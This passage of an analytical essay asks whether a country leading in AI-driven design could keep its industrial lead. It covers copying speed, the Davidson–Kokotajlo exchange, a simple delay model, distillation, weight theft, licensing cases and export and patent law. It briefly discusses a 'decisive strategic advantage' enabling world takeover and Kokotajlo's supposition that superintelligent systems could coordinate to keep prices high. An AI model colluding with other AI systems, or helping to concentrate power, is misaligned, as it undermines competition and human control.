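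Few Chinese manufacturers would want to send their records to an American AI company, and American manufacturers would be just as wary of a Chinese one. The leader may therefore have better AI while the follower has better data. In Lam's contest, general knowledge mattered most at the start, and the algorithms became useful only once they had data from close to the target. If factories follow the same pattern, the leader's AI would find a roughly working process sooner, but the follower's data would help more with the final adjustments that determine yield.

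## Whether copying keeps pace with new designs

A country that can copy everything the leader designs may still gain little if the copies arrive too late. The Soviet Union took two years to copy the B-29, and jet fighters soon made the copy an easy target. If AI improves designs much faster than engineers did in the 1940s, a design that takes two years to copy may be out of date before the factory finishes the first copy.

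Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about this in 2025, in the same exchange as their disagreement over ASML.

### Copying at human speed

If the leader's AI made technical progress 100 times as fast as people do now, engineers in other countries would still have to buy a new product, take it apart, work out how to make it and set up a production line. Kokotajlo expects copying to take about as long as it does today, because people would be doing it. Even if they needed only six months, the leader would meanwhile make as much progress as people now make in 50 years.

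Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already made a similar prediction about spying. (A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough to let its owner take over the world.) He thought that even if innovation sped up ten to a hundred times, leaks and spying would become only slightly faster, because they would involve the same kinds of people and institutions. His example was the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its atomic bomb four years after the United States. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses the same four years as evidence of how quickly rivals catch up, though whether four years is a short time depends on what the leader does with it.

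In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time in his 2019 argument. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. A stock of secret designs that would keep rivals a year behind today would then keep them only about five weeks behind. So faster innovation helps the leader only if the follower's own work doesn't speed up as much.

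In the 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo also argued that people would be unable to copy most of the leader's products, because some would work on principles people are not clever enough to understand and others would need manufacturing too delicate for people to do. People could eventually copy the simplest products, but by then the leader would have replaced those with better ones.

Difficulty understanding a product may be the smallest obstacle to copying it. Soviet engineers copied many parts of the B-29 without knowing why Boeing had made them that way. Delicate manufacturing is a more serious obstacle, as China's long struggle with jet engines shows, but it would also slow the leader's own factories. Some copies remain useful after they become obsolete, such as a robot that packs boxes, but an outdated fighter jet may be shot down.

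### When the copiers have AI too

Davidson replied that if AI makes designing 100 times faster, copying should speed up about as much. A copier even has an advantage, because it starts with clues such as the product itself and whatever its maker has published.

The two turned out to be picturing different situations. Kokotajlo was thinking of one country with superintelligent AI and people everywhere else working without AI. Davidson was assuming that the United States would reach superintelligence first, with China six months behind, and that European companies could use both countries' AI. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if countries such as Germany and Brazil had AI as good as the leader's. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would become less effective once AIs had replaced the employees who know the secrets, but he thought most copying starts from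 products on sale and published results.

Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagreed about what a six-month gap would mean. Kokotajlo used figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario he had co-written, in which a project six months behind still has AI that can't match the best human researchers when the leader's AI research is running at 100 times normal speed. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage might then be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that copying could be too slow in that case. But the figures are hypothetical, and Kokotajlo called the scenario's picture of the industrial explosion his "extremely unconfident best guess".

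Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree mainly about whether other countries would have time to catch up with the leader. Davidson expects AI's rapid self-improvement to slow down at some point, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. They would then have time to catch up if building up factories and robots takes many more years. Kokotajlo expects this buildup to overlap with AI's self-improvement, so that the leader controls more than half of the world's useful production before anyone else has comparable AI.

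Suppose the leader starts with a fifth of the world's factories and nobody else builds any. After six months, it will have half of the total if it doubles its factories every three months, but about 26 per cent if doubling takes a year. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. He thinks doubling in under three months is possible later, but hard to predict.

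### How fast people have copied products

People have already become much faster at entering each other's markets. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covers 46 major new products in the United States. Around 1900, competitors took an average of almost 33 years to enter a new product's market. For products launched between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years.

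That is nearly ten times as fast, without any help from AI, so Kokotajlo may be wrong to treat the speed of human copying as almost fixed. But the change took most of a century. Competitors may also have entered sooner for reasons other than faster copying, such as easier access to money or more confidence that the product would sell.

Mansfield's study of 48 products gives some support to Davidson's point about clues, since imitating a product took on average 70 per cent as long as developing it. If a company takes a year to develop each product and begins the next one at launch, a copier that starts on launch day will finish after about eight and a half months. The copy can then sell for three and a half months before the original company releases something better. If AI makes both companies ten times as fast, the copy still arrives before the next product.

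However, a leader with plenty of AI could work on several generations at once and launch new products much more often, so every copy might be a generation or two behind. The original product also helped some imitators much more than others. For about half of the products Mansfield studied, imitation took either less than 40 per cent as long as the original development or longer than it.

### How late a copy can be

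A follower with more factories can make up for using an older design by producing more units. A simple model illustrates roughly how old the design can be, though it is not a forecast.

Suppose the quality of the leader's designs doubles every T months, and the follower can make S times as many units as the leader. The follower's copies reach the market D months after the leader's originals. By then the leader's quality has doubled D/T times, so each of its current products is worth 2^(D/T) copies. The follower has the greater total as long as S is larger than that, which is the same as

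D < T log₂ S.

Here log₂ S is the number of doublings from 1 to S. The table gives the longest delay the follower can tolerate. It uses two values of S because China installs nearly nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States but has only about twice its manufacturing value added.

| Follower's capacity compared with the leader's | Quality doubles every year | Quality doubles every three months |
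|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 38 months | 9.5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 3 months |

The follower's advantage in factories affects the acceptable delay in copying less than the pace of improvement does. If the follower has nine times the leader's capacity instead of twice, the acceptable delay is only about three times as long, while designs that improve four times as fast cut it to a quarter.

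Russia took about two years to make its first 6,000 Shahed drones, even with Iran's help. In this model, a two-year delay would be short enough only in the case with nine times the leader's capacity and yearly doubling. CXMT's four years or more would be too slow in all four cases.

These limits define only when the follower would have more in total than the leader. Copying can still be worthwhile beyond them, because an old copy may be better than anything the follower could design itself.

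### When numbers can't replace quality

The model's most important assumption is that quantity can replace quality. A follower right at the limit, with nine times the leader's capacity, makes products that are each a ninth as good. Nine slow robots can pack as many boxes as one fast robot, although they take up more space and need more repairs. But adding copies doesn't help with a task that only the leader's robot can do, such as threading a cable.

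AI chips are somewhere in between. Nine chips, each with a ninth of a new chip's performance, can do as many calculations as the new chip, but they use nine times as much electricity if each draws as much power as the new one. They also spend time passing data to each other. A follower with cheap electricity might accept these drawbacks for work that divides easily between chips.

In some battles, numbers matter more than they do in the model. In the equation that Kazianis applied to air forces, strength rises with the square of the number of aircraft. The follower then stays ahead while S² is greater than 2^(D/T), so every limit in the table doubles. With twice the leader's capacity and yearly doubling, it would stay ahead with any delay under 24 months, instead of 12. This holds only if all the aircraft can fight at once.

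S also has to be specific to the product. A follower without EUV machines can't make a chip that needs them, so its S for that chip is zero and copying can't keep pace, however short the delay. China's large number of robot factories would not change this.

Finally, physical products have less room to improve than software and can't keep doubling in quality for long. If a gearbox already passes on 80 per cent of its motor's power, no design can double its efficiency. Once improvement slows, the follower can take longer to copy each design without falling further behind.

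### Why AI shortens analysis more than building

The follower's delay is the time it takes to obtain the design, work out how to produce it, and expand output. A hacker may get the files in minutes, but a company that has to buy the product must wait for it to go on sale. Working out how to make the product includes studying the design, choosing materials and machine settings, and running trials. Expanding output requires ordering tooling, training workers, and perhaps building a plant.

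AI should help most with the analysis needed to copy a design. The Design Conductor experiments showed that it can already redo a small chip layout in days, but it can't get a wafer through a factory in an afternoon. If a copy needs 24 months of analysis followed by 12 months of physical work, and AI speeds up only the analysis, the copy will still take at least 12 months.

| Speed-up of analysis | Analysis, months | Physical work, months | Total, months |
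|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 100 times | 0.24 | 12 | 12.2 |

Speeding up the analysis tenfold saves almost 22 months, and speeding it up a hundredfold saves only about two more. This weakens Kokotajlo's argument that a follower with second-rate AI would fall hopelessly behind. If the leader's AI did the analysis 100 times as fast as people and the follower's did it 10 times as fast, the follower would finish about two months later.

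But if quality doubled every three months, even the hundredfold speed-up would not be enough for a follower with nine times the leader's capacity. Its limit is 9.5 months, and the physical work alone takes 12. To meet the limit, it would have to get by with fewer trials, use plants it already has, or build faster.

A superintelligent AI might shorten the physical work too. Kokotajlo puts the chance that such AIs could develop nanobots (microscopic machines that build things) in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. The AIs would work out the theory in advance and then run only the most informative experiments, in thousands of laboratories at once. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent. If this happened, today's factories might matter very little, and the follower would lose most of its advantage from having more of them.

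### The leader has to build too

The model also assumes that the leader can manufacture a new design as soon as its AI produces one, but the leader also needs tooling, trials and workers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists factory construction time among the things that could slow automation even if AI improved quickly.

If a thief gets the files on the day the leader finishes the design, both countries can start preparing their factories at about the same time. If both then need 12 months of physical work, the follower is late only by the time it spends on analysis. With a tenfold speed-up, that is 2.4 months, which is below the lowest limit in the table. Without a speed-up, it is 24 months, which is within the limit only with yearly doubling and if the follower has nine times the leader's capacity.

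If the follower has to wait until it can buy the product, the leader will have finished its 12 months of physical work before the follower begins its own. In this example, stealing the files early would save the follower about a year compared with taking apart a finished product. A leader that can't prevent theft altogether would still gain by delaying it until production starts.

The follower's physical work may also take longer than the leader's. The leader's engineers can ask the designers which tolerances matter, which the follower's engineers can't do, and they can order special tooling before the design is finished. But the follower may already have suitable plants, while a leader with few factories has to build one.

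Very fast improvement in design would also cause problems for the leader. If quality doubles every three months and production takes a year to prepare, the leader will have a design 16 times as good by the time it makes its first product. It can keep making the old design or stop to retool, but it would lose much of its output if it retooled often. So for physical products, the useful rate of improvement depends on both how fast AI can design and how often factories can change what they make.

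### Learning from the leader's AI

A follower could also copy the leader's AI and use it to produce its own designs. The cheapest way is *distillation*, in which developers put many questions to a stronger model, keep the good answers and train their own model to produce similar ones.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents to see how Chinese developers use US AI models to train their own, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained a large Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one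 expensive question could be used many times.

Distillation can preserve selected skills in a small model that is cheap to run. This could be very useful to a country with many factories, because a factory that wants help with gearboxes doesn't need a model with unrelated skills. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper to use in manufacturing, although its documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

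In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from American models. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and think it has made their models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

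The scale of the copying does not show how much the companies gained from it. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Forethought's essay likewise describes DeepSeek's R1 as the result of copying American training techniques and improving on them. Copying also occurs from China to the US. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

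Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Developers may also lose access to the answers that distillation requires. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models might lose their advantage as American companies got better at detecting the practice. Outsiders also can't distil a model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

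### Stealing the model itself

A thief could instead take a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. They fit in a file, and anyone with enough suitable chips can run them and have the same abilities as the owner. This makes a model far easier to copy than a robot or a jet engine, because the thief doesn't have to improve manufacturing yields or train machinists. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which condenses a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, includes his warning that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of an AI that could do any remote job.

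Secrets have already leaked from AI companies. Axios reports that the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets can help a company train its own model, but stealing a trained model's weights would let it skip the training.

A stolen model also goes out of date. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public ones, so at the current pace, stealing a public model's weights would put a follower about three months ahead of where open-weight models would leave it. It would have to steal again to keep up. A more advanced model that the leader had not released would help more, but the leader would presumably guard it better. Kokotajlo expects hacking to become much harder once the leader's own AI is defending its computers.

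The follower also needs chips to run the model, and China is short of them. In November 2026 the US government announced further limits on sales of advanced chips to China. If the leader can run ten times as many copies of the same model, it can explore many more designs at once. That advantage matters less if testing and production are the main constraints in both countries.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen American advances to stay only one or two years behind in AI. China would try to win by putting its less capable AI into tens of thousands of humanoid robots, drones and weapons while the better American AI was still mostly answering questions in data centres. In the model above, China could accept a two-year gap if it had nine times the capacity, with yearly doubling, and both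 countries took equally long to turn a design into a product. With only twice the capacity, even a one-year gap would leave China at best level.

The present gap of about three months is shorter than every limit in the table except the lowest, which it roughly equals. A follower with twice the leader's capacity could therefore match its total even if design quality doubled every three months, provided the follower's AI is no further behind in engineering than in general tests. If quality instead doubled every two weeks, as it might in the sort of explosion Kokotajlo expects, a follower with nine times the capacity could match the leader only if its delay were about six weeks or less. Three months would then be far too long, but to take full advantage the leader would need factories that could switch to a new design every few weeks.

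## Selling, licensing or withholding designs

The owner of a good design can usually make more money by selling it than by keeping it, so a follower may not need to steal or copy it. Tom Davidson expects such sales to be the main way AI-generated designs reach other countries.

### Why designs would move by trade

Davidson argues in Forethought's essay that a country with very capable AI has plenty of engineering and planning, but still needs workers, machines and raw materials to turn plans into goods. The more engineering and planning it has, the more each additional factory is worth to it. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States.

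In his example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use the machines they already have to build better robots. American AI companies would compete fiercely for such customers, so he expects most manufacturing to happen abroad even if the United States has a big lead in AI. This would continue because each generation of robots would build the next in the same place.

In his exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, Davidson considered when an American AI company would help a German manufacturer copy American products. If two AI companies are equally advanced, or if several companies resell access to one model, the German manufacturer can probably buy help with almost anything, including copying. If one company both owns the AI and develops all the new products, it has a strong reason to refuse. In an intermediate case, one AI company sells access to many American manufacturers, who own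 the resulting designs. The AI company would still profit by selling access to German manufacturers who copy those designs, so Davidson thinks the US government would have to intervene to protect the American manufacturers.

Kokotajlo accepted that the leader's companies would produce and sell abroad. He disputed how much the other countries would gain from it.

### Where the goods are made and who profits

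Suppose a German factory makes a robot that sells for $50,000, and its parts, materials and wages cost $35,000. The remaining $15,000 is split between the factory's profit and the fee for the AI that designed the robot and ran the production line. If only one company supplies the AI, it might charge $14,000 and leave the factory $1,000. If several suppliers compete and the service costs them $500 to provide, the fee falls towards $500 and the factory keeps up to $14,500.

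Davidson points out that the German government could tax production in Germany. But a fee paid to an American supplier is a business cost, which reduces the profit that Germany can tax. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, Germany would collect $4,350 per robot in the competitive case and only $300 in the other case, apart from taxes on wages. It could tax the fee itself, although the supplier might respond by charging more or leaving. If many German factories made the same robot, competition would lower its price, and most of the gain would go to buyers.

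The German government would still have power over the German factory if an American company owned it. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Each government had power over the part of the company in its own territory, regardless of who owned the company.

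An AI supplier has a similar power if the factory depends on its service. A government that seized a robot factory could keep making the current robot, but the supplier could stop answering questions about faults and providing new designs. The damage would depend on how quickly designs improve and whether another supplier would help.

### When the factory owner takes the gain

The economist David Teece, who measured what it costs companies to move know-how abroad, also developed the standard theory of who profits from an invention. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) argued that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of the assets needed to make and sell a product rather than to its inventor. These *complementary assets*, as he called them, include factories, sales networks and repair services.

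The result depends on how well law or secrecy protects the invention, and on whether the assets are ordinary ones that many companies can supply or specialised ones that few have. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, gives running shoes as an example of a product that needs mostly ordinary equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles. The table applies his reasoning to a design made by AI.

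| | Many factories can make the product | Few factories can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Design is hard to copy | The designer gains most and can simply license it | The designer and the factory owners bargain, and the designer has time to build its own plant |
| Design is easy to copy | Competition lowers prices, so buyers gain most | The factory owners gain most |

The follower in the original argument, with its many factories and easily stolen designs, would belong in the bottom row. But its factories bring large profits only if other countries can't make the same product. A country with a thousand plants that can cast robot arms will earn little from each if the rest of the world has another thousand. So Harmonic Drive Systems or ASML might profit more from AI's designs than a country full of ordinary machine shops.

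Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI invented. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Its patents gave only limited protection, and competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. EMI lacked service and marketing more than factories. Hospitals needed training and repairs that it was not equipped to provide, while General Electric and another American company, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. New US rules on hospital spending had also shrunk the market, so copying was not EMI's only problem. Godfrey Hounsfield of EMI shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner in 1979, the same year that the scanner business's failure forced EMI to accept a takeover.

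An inventor can avoid EMI's fate by buying the scarce assets early, preferably before announcing the invention raises their price. An AI company could not do this for industry as a whole. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year would buy only 0.25% of it annually. But it might be able to buy the few plants that make a scarce gear or screw, if their governments allowed it.

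Teece also describes how an inventor can license a design while keeping part of it secret. Many petrochemical processes need a catalyst, whose most important properties come from its physical structure. A licensee can't work out how to make the catalyst by analysing it, so it has to keep buying from the inventor, who can cut off the supply if the licensee breaks the contract. The buyer of a robot that needs its maker's control software depends on the maker in the same way.

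Kokotajlo doubts that factory owners would get most of the gain. He expects only a few AI companies to compete, and he thinks superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep prices high unless very strong regulation prevented it. He compares the situation to the year 1500, when Europeans had the best ships but most of the world's labour and raw materials were elsewhere. Competition between European companies and nations did not give the other continents most of the gains from trade.

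Europeans used force as well as trade, so the comparison is better evidence about military power than about prices. Free open-weight models also limit what AI suppliers can charge, even if the best suppliers do not compete with each other. If the best model leaves a factory with $15,000 per robot before it pays for AI, and a free open-weight model would leave it with $12,000, the factory will not pay more than $3,000 per robot for the best one. This limit matters today because open-weight models are about three months behind. Kokotajlo could be right about the period he describes, in which nobody else has comparable AI.

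### AMD's processor designs in China

Three recent licences are better evidence than the scanner of what a buyer learns. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD licensed its processor technology to a group of Chinese companies and public bodies for $293 million plus royalties, according to TechSpot's *No Zen 2 for you*. The licensees could sell the resulting chips only in China. The technology included AMD's Zen design and the right to use x86, the instruction set for which most PC and server software is written. The x86 right was valuable in itself because very few companies have it.

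AMD set up two joint ventures, holding 51 per cent of the one that owned the x86 rights and 30 per cent of the other, Hygon. PC Gamer's *China starts building x86 processors based on AMD's Zen architecture* reports that AMD officially did not sell its final chip blueprints but let its partners design their own server processors. Burt's (2018) *Chinese Chip Maker Hygon Builds x86 Chips Modeled on AMD Epyc Design* reports that the first of these, Dhyana, was in production by July 2018. It was nearly identical to AMD's own server chip, except that it had different identification numbers and Hygon had added Chinese encryption standards.

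Two years is fast for a first server processor. The joint ventures already had a working design, and they did not have to build a plant, because a foundry made the chips.

AMD said in a statement reposted by MacSurfer that the US Commerce Department had told it beforehand that the technology was not restricted, that no agency had objected, and that the technology was less powerful than other processors on sale. In 2019 AMD said it would not extend the licence beyond the first generation of Zen, and Tom's Hardware reported that AMD was making no further transfers. Later that year, in June, the US government put Hygon and its partners on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them without a government licence.

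Hygon continued without AMD, developing further generations of processor from the original design. It sold shares to the public in Shanghai in 2022 and had revenue of about 9.2 billion yuan in 2024. After the transfers ended, Hygon no longer received AMD's improvements, but it kept what it had already learned, and its chips could still run a large body of existing software. It also had a protected market, because Chinese public bodies have been replacing foreign processors with domestic ones, so its revenue does not show that its chips match AMD's current ones.

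### CATL's battery technology in Michigan

The Chinese battery maker CATL has licensed its technology to Ford, so in this case know-how moves from China to the United States. Ford, which announced the plan in February 2023, owns and runs the plant in Marshall, Michigan, and has paid its full cost of about $3 billion. CATL receives licence and service fees. The plant makes lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which are cheaper than most other car batteries because they contain no nickel or cobalt.

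Ford (2026) says it talked to battery companies around the world and wanted a technology ready for large-scale production. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reports that Alan Clarke, a Ford vice-president, said working with CATL was the fastest way to build affordable electric cars in the United States and that CATL would help Ford learn to make the cells.

CATL supplies engineers as well as documents. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, describes a wall through the plant that separates cell production from battery pack assembly. CATL's engineers help adjust the equipment, train staff and raise output on the cell side, but they may not enter the pack side. Finished cells cross on a conveyor belt. Ford is thus protecting its pack design from CATL while learning from CATL how to make cells.

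The House Ways and Means Committee (2023) wrote to Ford that several hundred of the 2,500 promised jobs would go to CATL employees from China. The letter said these employees would set up and maintain the equipment, and that some would stay until about 2038. The chairmen who signed it opposed the deal, so they had reason to stress its dependence on China. Ford answered that it was creating 2,500 American jobs, according to The Detroit News. The plan has since shrunk from 35 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year to about 20, and from 2,500 jobs to about 1,700.

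Even with this much help, the work took more than three years. Workers assembled their first complete cells for testing in June 2026, according to Briscoe's *Blue Oval begins production in Marshall, 11,500 employment applications submitted* (2026). Production began in October, according to TechSpot's *Ford is using Chinese battery tech to build a cheaper EV pickup* (2026), and Ford shipped the first cells for prototype trucks in November. Construction and political opposition took up much of this time, so the three years do not measure how hard the know-how was to transfer.

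A cell takes about six and a half days to make and check. For five of those days it sits on a rack while staff watch for voltage changes that would reveal a hidden defect. The lines can assemble 40 cells a minute, so if Ford finds on the fifth day that a setting was wrong, it may have about 288,000 doubtful cells. CATL's engineers have seen many such faults, and Ford is largely paying for that experience.

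It is too early to know whether Ford could continue without CATL. Ford says it is building expertise that will also support its energy-storage business in Kentucky, which plans to start production in 2027. It is also researching a different battery chemistry. According to Huxiu, the long-term danger for CATL is that every problem its engineers solve makes Ford less likely to need them. CATL spent about 18.5 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026, and its future licence income will depend on staying ahead. In return, CATL earns money from an American plant without risking its own capital there. If the US government closed the plant or Ford's trucks sold badly, Ford would bear most of the loss.

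American law also encourages Ford to become independent. Ford could receive a tax credit of $35 for each kilowatt-hour of cells, or about $700 million a year at full output, which is 23 per cent of its investment. The House Select Committee on China (2026) says that a 2025 law denies the credit if a company has changed such a licence since the law took effect, or if the licence involves continuing technical dependence or revenue-sharing. Ford said in November that it still expected to qualify. In September, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had criticised Ford's ties to China. *Ford CEO says Duffy's letter reflected 'basic misunderstandings'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, replied that a five-minute call would have cleared up Duffy's "basic misunderstandings".

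### Ukrainian drones in Britain and Germany

Ukraine has good drone designs, but its factories are under attack, so it has begun making some of its drones abroad. In September 2025 the British government announced that it would mass-produce Octopus, an interceptor that Ukraine had developed with help from British scientists. It aimed to make thousands a month and send them to Ukraine. In Germany, the drone maker Quantum Systems and the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics formed a joint venture to make up to 10,000 of Frontline's drones a year, also for Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky received the first one near Munich in February 2026.

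These drones are simple enough for an experienced manufacturer to build from drawings and a list of parts. Ukraine can add knowledge of how they perform in combat. When Britain and Ukraine agreed in June 2025 to produce drones together, the British government said that data from the front would go straight to British production lines. It also said that drone technology was changing every six weeks on average.

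Britain or Germany could probably keep making the current version without Ukraine. But if the British figure is right, a factory that lost contact with Ukrainian users would miss eight or nine rounds of changes in a year, including answers to new kinds of Russian jamming. Because the files lose much of their value so quickly, Ukraine has less to fear from sharing them than AMD or CATL does from sharing theirs. Its partners also have little reason to cheat, since they want Ukraine to have the drones. A commercial buyer in a rival country would behave differently, and these production lines are too new to show how the arrangement works in the long run.

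### What American export rules cover

Either the owner of a design or a government can block its sale. The United States controls exports of ordinary goods and goods with both civilian and military uses under its Export Administration Regulations. These define *technology* as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and for tasks such as its installation and repair. The information may be in a drawing, a computer file, a manual or a conversation. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

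Whether the owner needs an export licence depends on the product and the destination. For many items on the control list, the rules cover only the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled level of performance. For an advanced machine tool, that might include the method for correcting tiny errors in its movement but not the drawing of its door. Most consumer goods and many industrial ones are not on the list, so a design for an ordinary warehouse robot could go to most buyers without a licence.

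A separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers weapons. It controls *technical data*, meaning information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a weapon, and *defense services*, which include training foreigners or helping them to produce weapons. The government can therefore block the export of design files and also stop engineers from explaining them to foreigners.

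Neither definition depends on who produced the information. If an AI in Virginia designs a missile component, the drawing is technical data, just as if an engineer had drawn it, and sending it abroad without approval is illegal. The rules don't settle who is responsible when a foreign customer types a question and the AI produces an answer containing controlled information. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a company renting out computing power was not normally the exporter of what its customers made with it. But that advice concerned customers who did their own engineering, and an AI that does the engineering itself is more like a consultant.

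The rules also exempt published information. An AI that repeats a textbook would usually comply, but one that combined ten published papers into a new process for making a controlled part might not, because nobody has published the result. An AI company would need to recognise such answers among the vast number its systems give. Davidson raises the possibility that the company could instruct its AI not to help foreign companies copy American products. But the AI would often have trouble telling copying from ordinary engineering, since a request to match a gear of certain dimensions might come from a repair shop. The rules do not apply to what a follower's own AI designs on its own computers.

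### The restriction on chip-design software

A government can also withhold the tools for making designs. Almost all advanced chip designers rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. Since 2022 the United States has controlled exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind.

In May 2025 the US government went much further, telling the three suppliers they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, about five weeks later, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths. The restriction was too short to show what Chinese designers would have done without new software. They could have kept using their installed programs for a while, but without updates or the suppliers' help with new manufacturing processes.

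The restrictions were expensive for the suppliers. China had provided about 16 per cent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 per cent of Cadence's in the previous year. In September Synopsys reported weak sales of its ready-made circuit designs, and its chief executive said the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China. He also mentioned problems with a major foundry customer, so the restrictions were not the only cause. Chinese software companies gained a strong selling point, because their customers now knew that American programs could become unavailable within days.

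The episode also showed that a country may be unable to use its near-monopoly on design tools against a rival that has a near-monopoly on something else.

### China's controls on batteries and AI

China restricts exports of know-how too. In July 2025 its commerce and science ministries added the technology for making several battery cathode materials to their list of restricted exports. The materials include the better grades of LFP powder, which coats one side of the battery cell. A Chinese company now needs a licence to pass this technology on abroad through a sale, an investment or technical cooperation.

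The rule covers how to make the powder, but not how to make cells from it. China produces nearly all of the world's LFP powder, so a foreign company can learn to make cells from CATL but still depend on China for the main material, much as Teece's licensees depended on the inventor's catalyst. The basic chemistry came from an American university in the 1990s, and other countries can develop their own powder, but they lack practice at making it cheaply.

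In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

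If China became the leader, this draft would let its AI companies sell designs to foreign factories while making it harder for them to hand over the model that produced the designs. A foreign factory could buy a better gearbox design through an app, but it would have to return to the Chinese company for the next one. Selling designs this way would bring in money and preserve China's ability to cut customers off, but it would not stop a customer from using the model's answers to train its own model.

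### Patents and secrecy

A designer who wants to sell a design safely would normally patent it first. Patents require an inventor, and in both the United States and China only a human can be one. A US appeals court confirmed this in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*, a case about two inventions that the applicant said an AI had made by itself. China's revised rules for patent examiners, in force since January 2026, also require inventors to be natural persons.

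People who use AI can still get patents. Under guidance the US patent office issued in November 2025, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and a person must have conceived the invention. American law defines conceiving an invention as having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. An engineer who designs a new robot knee and asks an AI to check its strength clearly qualifies, but one who asks for "a cheaper knee" and receives finished drawings may not. Under Chinese guidance, the test is similarly whether a person made a creative contribution to the essential features.

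In practice, a company can name the engineer who supervised the AI as the inventor, and the patent office will rarely check. But if the company later sues a rival for copying, the rival could demand the records of what the engineer asked and what the AI answered. If the AI did all the inventing, a court might cancel the patent. More designs would have this weakness as AI gets better at working without help.

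Patents have drawbacks for the leader even when they are valid. The patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months, so rivals can read it. An American patent doesn't prevent a Chinese factory from making the product for Chinese customers, so the owner also needs a Chinese patent and has to rely on Chinese courts to enforce it. Examining an application also takes years, and a fast-improving design may be obsolete by then.

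In both countries, the law protects a trade secret even if it has no inventor, as long as the information is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This gives owners of AI-generated designs a good reason to prefer secrecy. But Teece notes that secrecy works only if a company can sell its product without revealing how it works or how to make it. Secrecy therefore suits a process recipe much better than a robot arm, which a buyer in the United States may legally take apart. It also gives no protection against a rival whose own AI finds the same design.

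Weak patents could also change how designs are sold. An owner that can't stop a licensee from copying its design has reason to hire a contract manufacturer it trusts, keep part of the product on its own servers, or build its own plant. Designs would then spread more slowly than under licensing, even without government restrictions.

### What withholding costs the leader

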